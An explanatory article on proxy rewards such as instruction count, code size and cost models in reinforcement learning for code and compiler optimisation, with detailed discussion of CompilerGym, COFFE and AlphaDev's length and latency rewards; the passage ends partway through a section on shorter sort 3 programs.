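# Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning for program optimisation

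## What is a learned code optimiser, and what is it rewarded for?

A learned code optimiser is software that has learned by trial and error to improve other programs, usually by making them faster. During training it tries a change, receives a number called the reward that grades the change, and adjusts so that changes with high rewards become more likely. Its developers want the finished program to run quickly for its users, on their machines and with their data. Developers cannot measure that speed during training, so the reward has to be something else, such as an instruction count, the size of the compiled file, an estimate from a formula or a timing on one computer. Each of these is a proxy, a quantity that the optimiser improves in place of the one its developers want, and an optimiser that trains on a proxy has a proxy objective.

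### From source code to machine code

Many of these systems work on or inside a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Wang and O'Boyle (2018), in *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation*, say that compilers have two jobs, which are to translate a program correctly and to find the most efficient of the many correct translations. They call "optimisation" a misnomer for the second job, because until recently most people thought the optimum was too hard to find. Compiler writers instead relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that they hope will improve performance but that sometimes make it worse.

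A compiler usually has three parts. Lattner's *LLVM* describes this design for the widely used open-source compiler project of the same name. The front end parses the source code, checks it for errors and translates it into an intermediate representation (IR), the compiler's internal form. The optimiser improves the IR, and the back end turns the result into machine code for a particular kind of processor. LLVM's IR looks like a simple assembly language (the human-readable form of machine code) with few of the details of any real machine. For example, a C function whose whole body is `return a+b;` becomes two IR instructions, an `add` and a `ret`.

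LLVM's optimiser is a pipeline of passes, each making one kind of transformation. Users mostly pick a ready-made pipeline. In the version Lattner describes, LLVM's C compiler ran no optimisation passes at the setting `-O0` and 67 at `-O3`.

Dead code elimination is about the simplest pass, and there is rarely a reason not to run it. It deletes instructions whose results the program never uses. If a program computes `b = a * 4` and never reads `b`, the pass can remove the multiplication. According to LLVM's list of passes, it also rechecks the instructions that fed a deleted instruction, since they may now be dead too.

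Inlining is harder to judge. It replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. This removes the overhead of the call and lets other passes simplify the copy using information about the surrounding code. But the copies make the program bigger, and Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Magellan* that they can also worsen the use of the instruction cache, the small fast memory from which the processor reads its instructions.

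Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop several times, so that the program checks less often whether to repeat it. Suppose a loop runs for 1,000 iterations, each with two instructions of real work and three of bookkeeping. The processor executes 5,000 instructions. Unrolling the loop by four gives it eight instructions of work and three of bookkeeping, but it runs for only 250 iterations, so the processor executes 2,750. Unrolling has more than doubled the static instruction count (instructions in the program text), from 5 to 11, and nearly halved the dynamic instruction count (instructions the processor executes).

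The manual for GCC, another major compiler, stated that unrolling a loop "may or may not make it run faster". Bruant (2008), in *"may or may not", that is the question*, quoted the line to a GCC help list in some puzzlement, since fewer jumps and a freed register ought to help. But instructions take very unequal times, depending on caches and other machinery that neither count captures. GCC's ordinary `-O2` setting mostly avoids optimisations with such uncertain benefits. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* describes it as running nearly all the optimisations that involve no trade between space and speed.

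### Why no single setting is best

The effect of a pass depends on which passes ran before it. For example, inlining a function can leave dead code in the copy, which dead code elimination can remove only if it runs after inlining. Choosing which passes to run, and in what order, is called the phase ordering problem. *CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit that presents compiler problems in the form reinforcement learning software expects, offers 124 LLVM passes. These give about 10²¹ possible sequences of ten passes, and the toolkit sets no limit on sequence length.

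They gave five search methods an hour on each of 23 benchmark programs, with code size, binary size and runtime as separate targets. The best configuration was different for every program and every target. The best choice for a single optimisation decision also varies. Wang and O'Boyle cite work in which using one inlining rule for every program often performed poorly, and other studies in which the best inlining threshold varied by program. The best choice also depends on the hardware, and tuning a heuristic by hand for one processor architecture can take months or years.

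Searching for good optimisations works, but the search has to be repeated for each new program. A rule that carries over to new programs would be better. Learning one from examples would require examples labelled with the right answers, and Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *MLGO* that none exist for inlining, because nobody knows whether inlining a given call was the optimal choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for what the optimiser did.

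### One compiler episode

At each step $t$, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and is usually a neural network. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward, $R = \sum_t r_t$.

In CompilerGym's phase ordering task, the state is the program's IR as it currently stands, which the agent can receive as a short list of numbers that describe it. An action runs one pass. The reward is the improvement in whichever metric the researcher has chosen. Say the metric is static instruction count and the program starts at 500 instructions:

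- The agent runs `mem2reg`, which moves values from memory into registers, the processor's own storage slots. The count falls to 430, for a reward of 70.
- It runs `float2int`, which replaces some floating-point operations with integer ones. The count stays at 430, and the reward is 0.
- It runs dead code elimination, which deletes five instructions, for a reward of 5.

These numbers are made up, but they follow a real pattern. Facebook AI's announcement of the toolkit, *CompilerGym* (2021), reports random trials in which `mem2reg` was among the passes with the highest rewards, `float2int` consistently received zero reward, and `reg2mem`, which reverses `mem2reg`, received the lowest reward because it adds instructions.

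If $c_t$ is the instruction count after step $t$, the rewards add up to $(c_0 - c_1) + (c_1 - c_2) + \dots = c_0 - c_T$, which is the total number of instructions removed, here 75. The reward doesn't measure running time, so `float2int` earns zero even though an integer addition may well be quicker than the floating-point addition it replaced.

How does the policy change in response? Trofin and colleagues explain their own training method by way of a simpler one, REINFORCE, which adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient

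$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In words: after an episode, make the actions the agent took more likely, in proportion to $R$. The developers' wishes enter this formula only through $R$. If a strategy raises $R$ without making the program any faster, the update reinforces it just the same.

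### Three kinds of optimiser

Some agents build or transform one program step by step, as in the episode above. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes assembly code from scratch. Its state combines the program so far with the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on test inputs, and each action appends one instruction. The reward has one part for correctness and one for speed. For the speed part, the researchers used either a penalty on program length or measured runtime, which they call latency.

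Learned heuristics take over one kind of decision inside a compiler. In MLGO, which Trofin and colleagues built into LLVM, the policy decides at each function call whether to inline. The ideal reward for inlining is the number of bytes saved, which is the calling function's size before inlining minus its size after, plus the size of the inlined function if the compiler can now delete the original. In practice this reward needs a substitute, because inlining happens in the IR, before the final machine-code size is known. In Chen and colleagues' Magellan, a language model writes the heuristic as ordinary C++ code and improves it by evolutionary search, which depends just as heavily on how the code is scored.

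Language models can also write an entire fast program. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds execution time to a standard reward, which a model earns if its solution passes hidden tests. *MaxCode* (2026) treats optimising both C++ programs and CUDA kernels (small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors) as a reinforcement learning problem, and gives the model a written critique of each attempt's errors and bottlenecks.

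MLGO's policy only chooses whether to inline, and the compiler's existing code carries out the inlining, so a bad choice can make the program slow or large but not incorrect. AlphaDev and the language models can produce incorrect programs, so their rewards have to depend on correctness tests as well as speed.

### The proxies, from cheap to costly

| Proxy | Repeatable? | Depends on the machine? | Leaves out |
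|---|---|---|---|
| Static instruction count | Yes | Not when taken on the IR | How often each instruction runs, and for how long |
| Binary size | Yes | Yes, on the processor's instruction set | The same |
| Dynamic instruction count | Almost exactly | Yes, on the instruction set | How long each instruction takes |
| Cost model | Yes | Yes, on the processor it describes | Whatever its builders did not model |
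| Simulated cycles | Yes, with a deterministic simulator | On the simulated machine only | Differences between the simulated and the real processor |
| Measured runtime | No | Yes | Other machines and other inputs |

The order is approximate, because a formula that doesn't run the program can take less computation than counting executed instructions, and a detailed simulation can take longer than actually running the program.

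CompilerGym offers the static count (under the name "code size"), binary size and runtime as rewards. A typical static count takes nearly 200 times less time to compute than a typical runtime measurement. Binary size is sometimes the real goal, for example in mobile software, but it is a proxy when the aim of shrinking a program is to make it faster.

Tools such as Valgrind's *Cachegrind* measure dynamic counts. Cachegrind runs a program slowly and records exactly how many instructions it executes. Its developers write that execution time is generally the better metric "because it's what users perceive", but that it can vary by several per cent between identical runs, while the instruction count barely changes.

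A cost model predicts how long code will take without running it. Wang and O'Boyle describe it as a function "used as a proxy" so that a compiler can compare options without compiling and timing each one. For example, llvm-mca estimates how a specific processor would execute a sequence of machine instructions. According to LLVM's documentation, it does not model instruction fetch, branch prediction or the cache hierarchy, and it assumes an optimistic delay for every memory read.

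Simulation runs the program on a software model of a processor. Cachegrind simulates only the caches and branch prediction, and it counts cache misses and branch mispredictions but not cycles. Valgrind's developers leave this simulation off by default because it is "unlikely to reflect the behaviour of a modern machine".

Measured runtime is the only entry in the table that reflects everything the processor does. But each measurement covers one machine and one set of inputs under particular conditions, so runtime is also a proxy for speed in use, though a much closer one than the others.

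Proxies such as code size can be easier to learn from than measured runtime, even when runtime is closer to the real goal. Trofin and colleagues chose size over speed for their first project partly because size is easy to measure and free of noise. Chen and colleagues tried both, and they describe the size reward as "clear and deterministic" and the speed reward as noisy and much more computationally demanding. Chambon and colleagues report that when the reward includes timing, small problems such as measurement noise can swamp the signal, and the model ends up writing programs that are barely faster and more often wrong. An exact proxy may therefore train a better optimiser than a noisy measurement of runtime. Whether it does depends on how far the proxy diverges from actual speed once a policy is trained to optimise it.

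Reward and actual speed may well diverge, because a policy learns whatever increases its reward. Goodhart's law is the general form of this concern: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the 1,000-round loop, a policy trained on static instruction count will leave the code at five instructions. A policy trained on dynamic instruction count is rewarded for unrolling the loop completely, into 2,000 instructions with no loop bookkeeping. Each policy can earn its highest reward without learning which version runs faster.

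## Why can a program with fewer instructions run slower?

Instructions do not all take the same amount of time. A processor works in clock cycles, so a program's running time depends on how many instructions it executes, how many cycles they take on average, and how long a cycle lasts. University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics*, a course page, gives the standard identity, which also takes this form:

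$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{dynamic instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction}}{\text{clock frequency}}$$

Suppose a program executes 1.0 billion instructions at an average of 0.5 cycles each. (Averages below one are normal, because a processor can finish several instructions in the same cycle.) It takes 0.5 billion cycles, which is 0.17 seconds on a 3 GHz processor. An optimiser then rewrites the program to execute only 0.7 billion instructions, but these average 1.0 cycle each. The new version takes 0.7 billion cycles, or 0.23 seconds, so it runs for 40% longer despite executing 30% fewer instructions.

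Removing a fraction $f$ of a program's instructions makes it faster only if the average time per instruction rises by a factor of less than $1/(1-f)$. For a 30% cut the limit is 1.43, and in this example the average time doubled, so the program ran slower.

The slides for a standard textbook, Morgan Kaufmann's *Computer Abstractions and Technology* (2014), give an example in which instructions of types A, B and C take 1, 2 and 3 cycles. One version of a program uses two As, one B and two Cs, so it has five instructions and takes 10 cycles. Another replaces one C with two As, so it has six instructions but takes 9 cycles.

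### The static count is not in the identity

The identity uses the dynamic count. If instruction $i$ in the program text executes $n_i$ times, the dynamic count is the sum of the $n_i$. The static count is the number of instructions in the text.

Static and dynamic instruction counts can move in opposite directions. For example, unrolling the earlier 1,000-round loop by four raised its static count from 5 to 11 but cut its dynamic count from 5,000 to 2,750.

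Static size can still affect speed a little, because smaller code fits better in the instruction cache. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (2026) tested a transformation designed to shrink programs and found that it did not reliably make them faster. The average change in running time was 0.06%, which was not statistically significant. Fourteen individual programs became slower, by 4.48%, and seven became faster, by 3.39%.

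### What makes the average instruction cheap or expensive

*SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) measured all 52 programs in the latest version of a standard benchmark suite on one Intel server processor. The average number of cycles per instruction ranged from 0.22 in an encryption program to 2.9 in a solar physics simulation. Several mechanisms contribute to this 13-fold range.

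Some instructions take longer than others. The latency of an instruction is the number of cycles before another instruction can use its result. (The AlphaDev paper uses "latency" to mean the running time of a whole program.) Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #99*, used llvm-mca to simulate an Intel Skylake processor, on which copying a constant into a register takes one cycle, a step of a common checksum takes three, and a load from the fastest cache takes five. Division is slower still. Rühl, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *WINIC*, modelled a loop from an equation solver on an Arm server processor, and division accounted for 24 of its 36 cycles. Compilers often replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a few fast instructions, which raises the instruction count but usually saves time.

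The time an instruction takes may depend on which of its inputs it is waiting for. Rühl and colleagues measured an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The result arrives four cycles after the numbers to be multiplied are ready, but only two cycles after the number to be added. A loop therefore took two cycles per iteration where a standard model had predicted four.

Processors also execute instructions in parallel. The Arm processor in that experiment, a Neoverse V2, sends work to its execution units through 17 ports. Two lead to units that multiply integers, so it can start two integer multiplications every cycle. But instructions can run in parallel only if none needs another's result.

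A series of instructions in which each one needs the result of the one before is called a dependency chain, and its total latency sets a minimum running time. Suppose that each round of the 1,000-round loop loads a number and adds it to a running total, and that the addition has a latency of four cycles. Each addition has to wait for the previous one, so the loop takes about 4,000 cycles. The unrolled loop still contains 1,000 additions in a single chain, so it also takes about 4,000 cycles. Unrolling has removed 45% of the executed instructions and saved almost no time. A programmer could instead keep four separate totals and combine them at the end. This version executes three more instructions than the unrolled loop and takes about 1,000 cycles, because four chains now run side by side. (With floating-point numbers, the rounding may differ slightly.)

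In Kennelly's checksum example, a 32-instruction program runs sixteen checksum steps in a row, each using the previous result, and takes 51 cycles. Splitting the steps into three independent streams raises the count to 36 instructions but cuts the time to 22 cycles. A fourth stream would not help, since only one port can execute checksum steps and three streams already keep it busy. These figures are simulated, and the code does not combine the streams properly. But Google's real checksum routine uses the same technique, and when Kennelly removed the extra streams, the benchmark at size 10,000 went from 907 cycles to 3,634.

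Deleting an instruction outside the longest chain may save no time. Kennelly simulated a six-instruction function whose longest chain was three loads, one after another. Removing a load from outside that chain left five instructions, but the function still took 19 cycles.

Vector instructions perform the same operation on several values at once, so they reduce both the instruction count and the time, though not always in proportion. They can also have a long start-up time. Kennelly compared two ways to calculate how much space numbers will occupy when stored. The ordinary version takes 9 cycles for one number and about 1.34 cycles per number in a long run. The vector version takes 29 cycles for a batch of 32 numbers and averages 0.38 cycles per number over 100 batches. This makes the vector version much faster for a long list, but a poor choice for a single number.

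Memory access can affect running time more than any of the factors above. A load counts as one instruction whether it takes five cycles to read from the fastest cache or hundreds to read from main memory. Lin and colleagues sampled a benchmark based on the LLVM compiler every 10 milliseconds. With one of its inputs, the program spent about 20% of its running time in slow stretches that contained only 0.7% of its instructions, and these stretches coincided with high rates of cache misses. If an optimiser could delete every instruction in them, the dynamic instruction count would fall by only 0.7%, but the running time would fall by about 20%.

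The last mechanism is branch misprediction. A branch is an instruction that decides which code runs next. Processors predict the outcome and start executing the predicted path before the outcome is known. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards that work and restarts on the correct path. The discarded work adds to the running time but not to the dynamic instruction count. In an image compression program that Lin and colleagues measured, the processor mispredicted 7.2% of branches and lost 28% of its capacity as a result.

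Removing a branch can therefore make a program faster even when it adds instructions. For example, a branch might skip three instructions half the time, in an unpredictable pattern, with a penalty of 16 cycles for each wrong prediction. The penalties would then average 8 cycles each time the program reaches the branch. Running the three instructions every time and then selecting the right result would remove the penalty and add about 1.5 instructions on average.

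### The case for counting anyway

Some people who know about all of these mechanisms still defend instruction counts. They mainly argue that a measurement must be stable to detect a small improvement.

Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *COFFE*, a benchmark for the speed of Python code written by language models. They ran each reference solution from four existing sets of programming exercises 12 times on one Intel server. After dropping the highest and lowest measurements, they calculated how much the other ten varied relative to their average. They then calculated the correlation between instruction count and execution time.

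| Problem set | Correlation | Variation in execution time | Variation in instruction count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.00 | 5.65% | 0.005% |
| MBPP | 1.00 | 5.31% | 0.004% |
| Code Contests | 0.99 | 2.37% | 0.003% |
| APPS | 0.96 | 2.47% | 0.003% |

The instruction count was roughly 800 to 1,300 times more stable than the running time (Peng and colleagues put it at over 1,000), and the two were almost perfectly correlated. Peng and colleagues therefore scored 14 language models by instruction count. A model's solution passes if it is correct and executes fewer instructions than the best reference solution. The tests use large inputs because a slow algorithm can look as good as a fast one on small inputs. The highest pass rate on single-function problems was 47%, although the same model solved 80% of them correctly. The reported "speedup" figures are also ratios of instruction counts,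 so GPT-4o's 8.28 does not mean that its programs ran 8.28 times as fast.

Software projects also use instruction counts to catch changes that make a program slightly slower. The Rust project tracks its compiler's speed on a public website, where instruction count is the default metric. In a forum thread titled *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, one participant argued for switching to cycles because some instructions take much longer than others. Nicholas Nethercote, the author of Cachegrind, defended the default. He agreed that elapsed time is "the ultimate metric", but said it varies too much to reliably reveal changes of less than 1%, whereas instruction counts can reveal a change of 0.3%.

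Nethercote gave the results for a tiny change that should have had no effect on speed. Most of the instruction counts moved by less than 0.2%, and the worst by 1.3%, while many of the times moved by more than 1%, and the worst by 9.7%. He considered cycles a closer proxy for time than instructions, but nearly as noisy as time itself, so he saw little advantage in them. He listed ways that counts and times can diverge, including cache misses, mispredictions and slow instructions such as division, but said that in his experience a large divergence was "extremely rare in practice".

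Other compiler developers have reached similar conclusions. Seward, Bouvier and Schneidereit (2020) discussed which metric to use for the Cranelift compiler. Seward had been tuning its register allocator, the part that determines which values stay in registers, with a series of changes that each altered the instruction count by about 1%. He said the work would have been impossible with running times alone.

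An instruction count can also help explain a timing. Abseil (2021), a Google software project, notes that a small change in how a program is laid out in memory can increase branch mispredictions and make the program look slower. Developers generally cannot fix this, so if the time and the mispredictions have risen but the instruction count hasn't, they can stop investigating. The OCaml language project publishes both running times and instruction counts, and its announcement, *Sandmark Nightly Service now reports Instructions Retired along with Time*, advises readers to use them together.

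### Why a high correlation may not help an optimiser

Peng and colleagues use the identity at the start of this section to justify counting instructions. They say that cycles per instruction and clock frequency depend on the machine, so instruction count is the only factor that depends on the program. By this argument, a program with a higher count must be less efficient on the same machine. The Morgan Kaufmann slides contradict the claim about cycles per instruction, listing the compiler, the programming language and possibly the algorithm among the things that affect it. Lin and colleagues' 13-fold range on a single processor also contradicts it.

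Peng and colleagues could still find correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 because different programs can have very different instruction counts. In Lin and colleagues' suite, the counts run from 494 billion to 141 trillion, a factor of nearly 300, which is far larger than the 13-fold range in time per instruction. When counts differ this much, the program with more instructions will nearly always take longer.

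The effect is easy to put in numbers. Write $N$ for the dynamic count, $C$ for cycles per instruction and $T$ for time. At a fixed clock frequency, $\log T$ equals $\log N + \log C$ plus a constant. If $N$ and $C$ vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_C$ on the log scale, the correlation between $\log N$ and $\log T$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_N}{\sqrt{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_C^2}}$$

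Suppose $\sigma_C$ is 0.2. Across unrelated programs, $\sigma_N$ might be 1.0, which gives a correlation of 0.98. Among versions of one program, $\sigma_N$ might be only 0.1, which lowers the correlation to 0.45. The processor is the same and the time per instruction varies just as much, but the instruction counts are closer together. The correlation can even be negative if the changes that remove instructions tend to make the remaining ones slower.

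An optimiser compares versions of the same program, but *COFFE* provides little evidence about such comparisons. HumanEval and MBPP have only one reference solution per problem, so their correlations of 1.00 are based only on solutions to different problems. Code Contests and APPS have dozens of solutions per problem, but *COFFE* reports a single correlation for each set, which mixes comparisons within problems with comparisons between them.

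Counting instructions also works relatively well for Python. Most of the instructions in a Python run usually belong to the interpreter, the program that carries out the Python code, so different Python programs give the processor similar work. In Lin and colleagues' suite, the interpreter's time per instruction stayed within 7% from one input to another, while that of a program that designs logic circuits varied almost threefold.

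Lin and colleagues compared two versions of each program by compiling the whole suite with GCC 13 and GCC 15, using the same settings, and running both sets on the same machine. For 43 of the 52 programs, the instruction count and the number of instructions per cycle both changed by less than 10%. For the other nine, at least one of the two changed by 10% or more. Six of those nine show the range of outcomes. Each figure is the change from GCC 13 to GCC 15.

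| Program | Instructions executed | Cycles per instruction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (`stockfish_r`) | −79% | +100% | −58% |
| Machine translation (`marian_r`) | −22% | −13% | −32% |
| Electromagnetics (`fotonik3d_r`) | −18% | +18% | −4% |
| Hydrodynamics (`cloverleaf_s`) | −16% | +16% | −3% |
| Graph search (`graph500_s`) | 0% | +26% | +26% |
| DNA analysis (`diamond_s`) | +7% | −46% | −42% |

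The instruction count predicted the direction of the change in running time fairly well, but not its size. Instructions and time rose or fell together in seven of the nine programs. However, the electromagnetics program executed 18% fewer instructions and gained almost no speed, while the program that sped up most, apart from the chess engine, executed more instructions than before.

None of the nine combines far fewer instructions with a longer running time, as the worked case at the start does. But GCC's developers want faster programs, so a change that reduced the instruction count but made programs slower would have been unlikely to get into a release. An optimiser that trains on instruction count doesn't take running time into account, so it will keep such a change.

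Developers who defend counting instructions also check the count or limit when they use it. Nethercote regularly checks elapsed time to make sure that the count is not misleading. In *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?*, Tratt (2022) says he mostly uses counts for individual functions, and sometimes for small changes to a large program, though he finds it hard to say which changes are small enough to be safe. He also describes a case in which relying on the count would have led him to the wrong decision. His program searched a large collection of files for a pattern, and he split it into two threads so that it could search one file while loading the next. The threads had to communicate, so the program executed about 5% more instructions, but it finished about 7% sooner. A reward based on instruction count would have penalised a policy for making this change.

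The risk also depends on how much the policy can change the program. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of solutions to the same problem by the logarithm of their instruction counts, using inputs that bring out differences between algorithms. For a list of 100,000 items, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs about 6,000 times as many as one that takes $n \log_2 n$, and no plausible difference in cycles per instruction could reverse that ranking. But a policy that reorders compiler passes or rearranges a few lines of assembly may reduce the count by only a few per cent, and an equally small rise in cycles per instruction would cancel the gain.

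## What did AlphaDev find when rewarded for length and when rewarded for latency?

AlphaDev writes programs of a few dozen assembly instructions, and at that scale instruction count is a risky guide to speed. Mankowitz and colleagues trained it with a reward for length and with a reward for measured latency, and checked how closely length and latency were correlated.

Most of AlphaDev's tasks were small sorting routines. A library that sorts a long list splits it repeatedly and passes the smallest pieces to routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers, called sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5. The tasks also included VarSort3, VarSort4 and VarSort5, which each accept any number of elements up to the number in the routine's name.

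### The assembly game

AlphaDev starts each game with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. The main instructions are `mov`, which copies a value; `cmp`, which compares two values; and `cmov`, which copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. The VarSort routines also need jumps. After each turn, the system runs the program on test inputs and computes a correctness reward by comparing the output with the right answer. AlphaDev wins if its final program is correct and fast.

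The human benchmarks for the fixed sorts are sorting networks, which are fixed series of compare-and-swap steps. Each step takes four instructions (a `mov`, a `cmp` and two `cmov`s), and each number needs one instruction to load it and one to store it. A network with $c$ steps for $n$ numbers therefore has $4c + 2n$ instructions. Sort 3 needs three steps, so its network has 18 instructions.

The tests for a fixed sort cover every possible ordering, including ties. There are 13 orderings of three numbers, 541 of five and 4,683 of six. Sorting networks need fewer tests, because a theorem guarantees that a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. The theorem does not hold for all assembly programs. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-element list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. AlphaDev's shortest correct sort 4 has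 28 instructions, so a length reward combined with the zeros-and-ones test would have favoured the incorrect program. The researchers restricted the use of `cmov` to make the zeros-and-ones test valid, and then used that test for sort 6 to sort 8.

AlphaDev chooses its moves much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, does. A neural network takes the current state as input and outputs a policy and a value, which is a prediction of the reward still to come. Before each move, a tree search guided by both explores possible continuations. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search favoured.

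### Two rewards for speed

The length reward, a penalty for each instruction, takes almost no computation. The latency reward needs a timing service, which takes 1,000 measurements of each program it times, each covering 10,000 random inputs, and returns the fifth percentile. The researchers chose a low percentile because they assumed that most disturbances only make a program slower. They used 10 machines during training and 100 for the final comparisons.

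Timing every candidate this way would take far too long. The network therefore has two value outputs, or heads, one for correctness and one for latency. Mankowitz and colleagues report that two heads worked substantially better than one. The latency head learns from the programs the service has timed, and the search uses its predictions in place of new measurements. AlphaDev timed less than 0.002% of the programs it generated, which would be fewer than 240 of the 12 million programs in its largest search. So even with the latency reward, a learned cost model guides nearly every decision.

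### How closely length tracked latency

The researchers used a variant called AlphaDev-S to generate correct programs of different lengths for each routine, then timed them. These timings compare versions of the same routine, unlike Peng and colleagues' correlations for Python.

| Routine | Branches | Correlation of length and latency |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | No | 1.00 |
| Sort 4 | No | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 | No | 0.98 |
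| Sort 6 | No | 0.99 |
| Sort 7 | No | 0.98 |
| VarSort3 | Yes | 0.65 |
| VarSort4 | Yes | −0.02 |
| VarSort5 | Yes | −0.68 |

Without branches, the processor executes every instruction exactly once, so the static and dynamic instruction counts are equal. The programs also use only three kinds of instruction and a handful of numbers, so the time per instruction can't vary much. If the time per instruction is independent of length, a correlation of 0.98 implies that it varies only about a fifth as much as length does.

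In a program with branches, the number of instructions in the code (the static count) can differ from the number executed (the dynamic count). The human-written VarSort5 checks how many numbers it has and then runs the matching sorting network. The networks for two, three, four and five numbers have 8, 18, 28 and 46 instructions, which together make up 100 of the program's 115. The length reward counts all 100, but an input of two numbers executes only 8 of them and an input of five executes 46.

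Sharing code between several cases can make a program shorter, but it may also send some inputs through more instructions, or through extra jumps that the processor mispredicts. Among the VarSort5 programs, the longer ones tended to be faster, so a length reward would on average have favoured slower programs.

These samples are small. Judging by the p-values in the supplement, the sort 3 correlation comes from fewer than ten programs. The VarSort3 correlation comes from about nine and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The VarSort5 correlation comes from about thirty and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

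### What AlphaDev found

This table compares AlphaDev's programs with the human benchmarks. The latencies are readings from the processor's cycle counter.

| Routine | Human length | AlphaDev length | Human latency | AlphaDev latency | Change in latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – | – | – |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | −3.9% |
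| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | −5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | −5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 295,358 | 97,184 | −67% |
| Contest problem | 13 | 29 | 86,056 | 75,973 | −12% |

The VarSort lengths come from training with the length reward, and the latencies come from separate training with the latency reward, so the 5.3% speedup over the human VarSort4 can't be attributed to the 37-instruction program. Mankowitz and colleagues do not report the latency of their shortest VarSorts, so we don't know how much slower, if at all, they were than the programs trained for latency. The VarSort programs in Google DeepMind's *AlphaDev* code repository have 25, 57 and 80 instructions, compared with 21, 37 and 63 for those found with the length reward. The repository does not identify the reward used to find its programs. If it was latency, the faster VarSort4 is 20 instructions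 longer than the shortest one.

AlphaDev's best-known discoveries are two tricks that each save one instruction. The AlphaDev swap move applies to Sort 3, which starts by ordering B and C so that B ≤ C. The rest of the network then puts min(A, B, C) in first place, but min(A, B) is enough because B ≤ C. The AlphaDev copy move applies to part of a network for eight numbers, where earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C). There, AlphaDev replaced max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)).

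In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) found that one rule explains the savings. A compare-and-swap step begins by copying a value into a spare register, and AlphaDev omits the copy when a register already holds the needed value. They wrote a program that checks every step of a network for this opportunity. It matched AlphaDev on sort 3, sort 6 and sort 8, used one more instruction on sort 5, and cut sort 7 to 74 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 76. It also worked on networks for up to 128 numbers.

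These tricks remove a copy between registers, which is one of the least demanding instructions for a processor. Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that a modern processor can carry out this copy by relabelling the registers, without using an execution unit, although it still has to fetch and decode the instruction. The length reward is the same for removing this copy as for removing a slow multiplication.

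In VarSort4, AlphaDev reorganised the whole routine. The human version picks one of three separate networks. AlphaDev's version sends two numbers to sort 2, but with three or four it immediately sorts the first three. A simplified routine then puts any fourth number in its place, which takes less work because the other three are already in order. Mankowitz and colleagues credit this routine with large savings in length and latency.

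VarInt decodes numbers in a compact format that Google uses to store and send data. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, plus one bit that shows whether another byte follows. A decoder normally needs one instruction to test that extra bit and another to clear it. With the latency reward, AlphaDev found a single `add` that does both. Its program is four instructions (13%) shorter than the human one and about three times as fast on single values. Unlike the human version, it has no branches, which probably explains more of the speedup than the shorter length does.

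The two rewards conflict on the contest problem. AlphaDev, trained on latency, replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. Its program has 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but runs 12% faster, so a length reward would have ranked the human solution higher.

### Searching by length and timing afterwards

AlphaDev-S is a cheaper compromise. It replaces reinforcement learning with a random search, which repeatedly edits a program by changing, swapping or adding instructions. It usually keeps an edit that lowers the cost

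$$c = \text{correctness error} + \alpha \times \text{length}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much length matters. Timing the program after every edit would be too slow, so the search uses length throughout. When it ends, the researchers time the correct programs it has found and keep the fastest.

AlphaDev-S never produced a correct sorting routine from an empty program. When it started from a nearly optimal one, it matched AlphaDev's lengths on sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 with less computation, and its latencies were competitive. On the VarSorts, its programs were slower than AlphaDev's, even when it started from a nearly optimal program.

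Mankowitz and colleagues take the VarSort result as a sign that AlphaDev does better when length is no longer a usable proxy for latency. That fits the correlations, but AlphaDev-S differs from AlphaDev in more than its reward. It examined up to 31 trillion programs to AlphaDev's 12 million, but mostly stayed close to its starting point, and the researchers attribute its failures to this limited exploration. A cleaner test would be to train AlphaDev on VarSort with the length reward, time every correct program it generated, and compare the fastest with the latency-trained result.

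### Shorter programs, and faster ones of equal length

Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no sort 3 program has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published sort 3 programs with 14 and 15 instructions.

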